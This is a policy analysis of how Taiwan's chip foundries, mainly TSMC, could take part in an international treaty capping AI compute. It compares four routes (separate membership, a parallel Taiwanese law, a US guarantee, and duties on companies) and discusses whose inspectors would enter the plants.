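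Trump and Xi discussed Taiwan when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, but the published account of their conversation comes from the Chinese side. Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper citing the Xinhua news agency, reported that Xi told Trump to "do the right thing" on Taiwan and avoid major disruptions to relations. Trump reportedly said the United States does not support "Taiwan independence". ABC News' *Xi tells Trump US must do 'the right thing' over Taiwan* (2026) also relied on Xinhua, in a translation in which Xi warned of "great turbulence".

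The White House had not published an account of the meeting when Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* appeared, and Xinhua did not quote Trump at any length, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Says US Does Not Support Taiwan Independence in Meeting With Xi*. If Xinhua's report is accurate, Trump repeated the old American formula that the US does not support Taiwan independence, but did not say that Washington "opposes" it, as Beijing has sought. Taiwan's Mainland Affairs Council, which handles relations with China, had said that Taiwan would be a peripheral issue at most. Zack Cooper of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, doubted that the two leaders had reached any agreement on the island (Fakti's *Expert*). The declaration they issued with Vladimir Putin the same day didn't address Taiwan either, according to HeadTopics' *Trump addresses Xi, Putin meeting after 'historic'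 trilateral summit* (2026).

Trump's remarks on AI the next day may matter more for a compute agreement. He told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails, the two of us", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He gave no details. If those guardrails ever limited global chip production, the US and China would be deciding how much TSMC could produce without Taiwan having taken part in the talks.

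### Four routes compared

There are four workable ways to bring Taiwan's factories under an agreement. The answers in the table are judgements, because nobody has publicly proposed any of the four ways to Beijing.

| Route | Could Beijing accept it? | Would people in Taiwan have a say? |
|---|---|---|
| Membership as a separate customs territory or "chip-producing entity" | Possibly, if China joined first and the name were neutral | Yes, through the government they elect |
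| A parallel promise by Taiwan, outside the treaty | It could ignore the promise, but might oppose inspections | Over their own law, but not over the treaty it copies |
| A guarantee by the United States | Uncertain, because it would formalise an American role on the island | Only if Taiwan's legislature approved it |
| Duties on companies such as TSMC | Yes in form, though China condemns American rules of this kind | No |

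#### Membership under another name

China accepted Taiwan as a WTO member when it badly wanted to join too, and it has since grown less flexible. From 2009 to 2016 Taiwan attended the World Health Organization's annual assembly as an observer. The invitations stopped in 2017, after Taiwanese voters elected a president whom Beijing distrusted. A chip treaty should make Taiwan's membership permanent, because Beijing could try to block a yearly invitation each time it came up.

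The customs label also fits only rules about exporting chips, while a compute cap would apply to training runs and data centres inside Taiwan. The fisheries wording is more flexible because it describes an activity rather than a kind of territory. Beijing has its own reason to agree, because if it wants proof that American companies are keeping to a cap, the best evidence is the number of chips TSMC ships to them.

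People in Taiwan would be represented best this way, because their elected government would negotiate the terms, vote on changes and be able to leave. Some of them might still resent their government having to take part under the name "Chinese Taipei".

#### A parallel promise

Taiwan can copy a treaty into its own law without anyone's permission, and it has often done so. After the UN returned Taiwan's ratification of the convention on discrimination against women, Taiwan made the convention part of its domestic law and invited foreign experts to review its record. It also banned trade with North Korea in 2017 to match the Security Council's sanctions.

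Taiwan's legislature could pass a compute law despite China's objections, but China could stop the treaty's organisation from sending inspectors if the organisation's decisions needed its consent. Independent experts might check Taiwan's compliance instead, as they did for the UN convention on discrimination against women, but other governments would probably trust them less than an official agency with secret production figures.

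Taiwan's voters could elect a government that repealed the law, which gives them more control than the IAEA arrangement does, but they would have no influence over the treaty. Norway is in a similar position, because it applies most of the European Union's market rules without a vote on them. However, Norway chose to stay out of the Union, whereas Taiwan would have no choice about being outside the treaty.

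#### An American guarantee

The United States could promise the other parties that chips made in Taiwan would comply, and its leverage over TSMC would let it keep that promise. Beijing might prefer dealing with Washington to having Taiwan take part. But it considers American involvement in Taiwan interference in its internal affairs, and in 1971 it only had to tolerate an existing arrangement, whereas now it would have to agree to a new one.

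The United States, Taiwan's guarantor, might bargain with Taiwan's interests. According to ABC News, Trump has held up a $14 billion arms package for Taiwan that Congress approved in January 2026, and has said it could serve as a "negotiating chip" with Beijing. A president could use production limits the same way. Taiwan could protect itself by signing an agreement with Washington beforehand, through the unofficial offices that the two governments use instead of embassies. If Taiwan's legislature had to approve that agreement and any change to it, the United States could promise other countries only what Taiwan had already accepted.

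#### Duties on companies

A treaty could instead oblige its members to ensure that their companies buy chips only from plants that accept inspection. Nvidia would then have to require TSMC by contract to accept inspection, and ASML could make acceptance a condition of servicing machines. The BIS rule of November 2026 already works partly like this, because its licence duties fall directly on foundries and, as Holland & Knight noted, on the companies that package their chips.

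This route does not imply that Taiwan is a state, so Beijing would have the fewest grounds to object to it. Beijing called the November rule "long-arm jurisdiction", but it would struggle to make that complaint about a treaty it had signed.

This arrangement would weaken Taiwanese democracy, because TSMC's managers would negotiate with foreign governments about the island's most important industry, and foreign investors own most of the company. Taiwan's government could still object, since it treats advanced chip technology as a matter of national security, and it could forbid TSMC to hand over information. If Taiwanese law conflicted with the treaty, TSMC could not comply with both.

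### Who would go inside the plants?

Whichever route the parties chose, Taiwan would worry about the inspectors' nationality. Under MIRI's draft treaty, some of them would be Chinese. A Chinese engineer who spent a week in a TSMC plant could learn things that SMIC has failed to work out in years, and Taiwan's military would worry about what else the engineer was looking at. States under IAEA inspection can refuse individual inspectors, and Taiwan would need the same right. Inspectors also wouldn't need to see how the plant works. To count chips, they mainly need the number of wafers that go in, the share of chips that work and the serial numbers of the finished chips.

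Negotiators will be tempted to begin with duties on companies and an American guarantee, because these would embarrass Beijing least. Both could start quickly, and a parallel Taiwanese law would strengthen them. But once the other governments had reliable chip counts, they would have little reason to reconsider giving Taiwan a seat. The 1971 nuclear arrangement has lasted 55 years without giving Taiwan a vote. It would help if the substitute arrangements lapsed after, say, five years unless Taiwan's legislature renewed them. Taiwan could then ask for a seat in return for TSMC's figures, which the other parties need.
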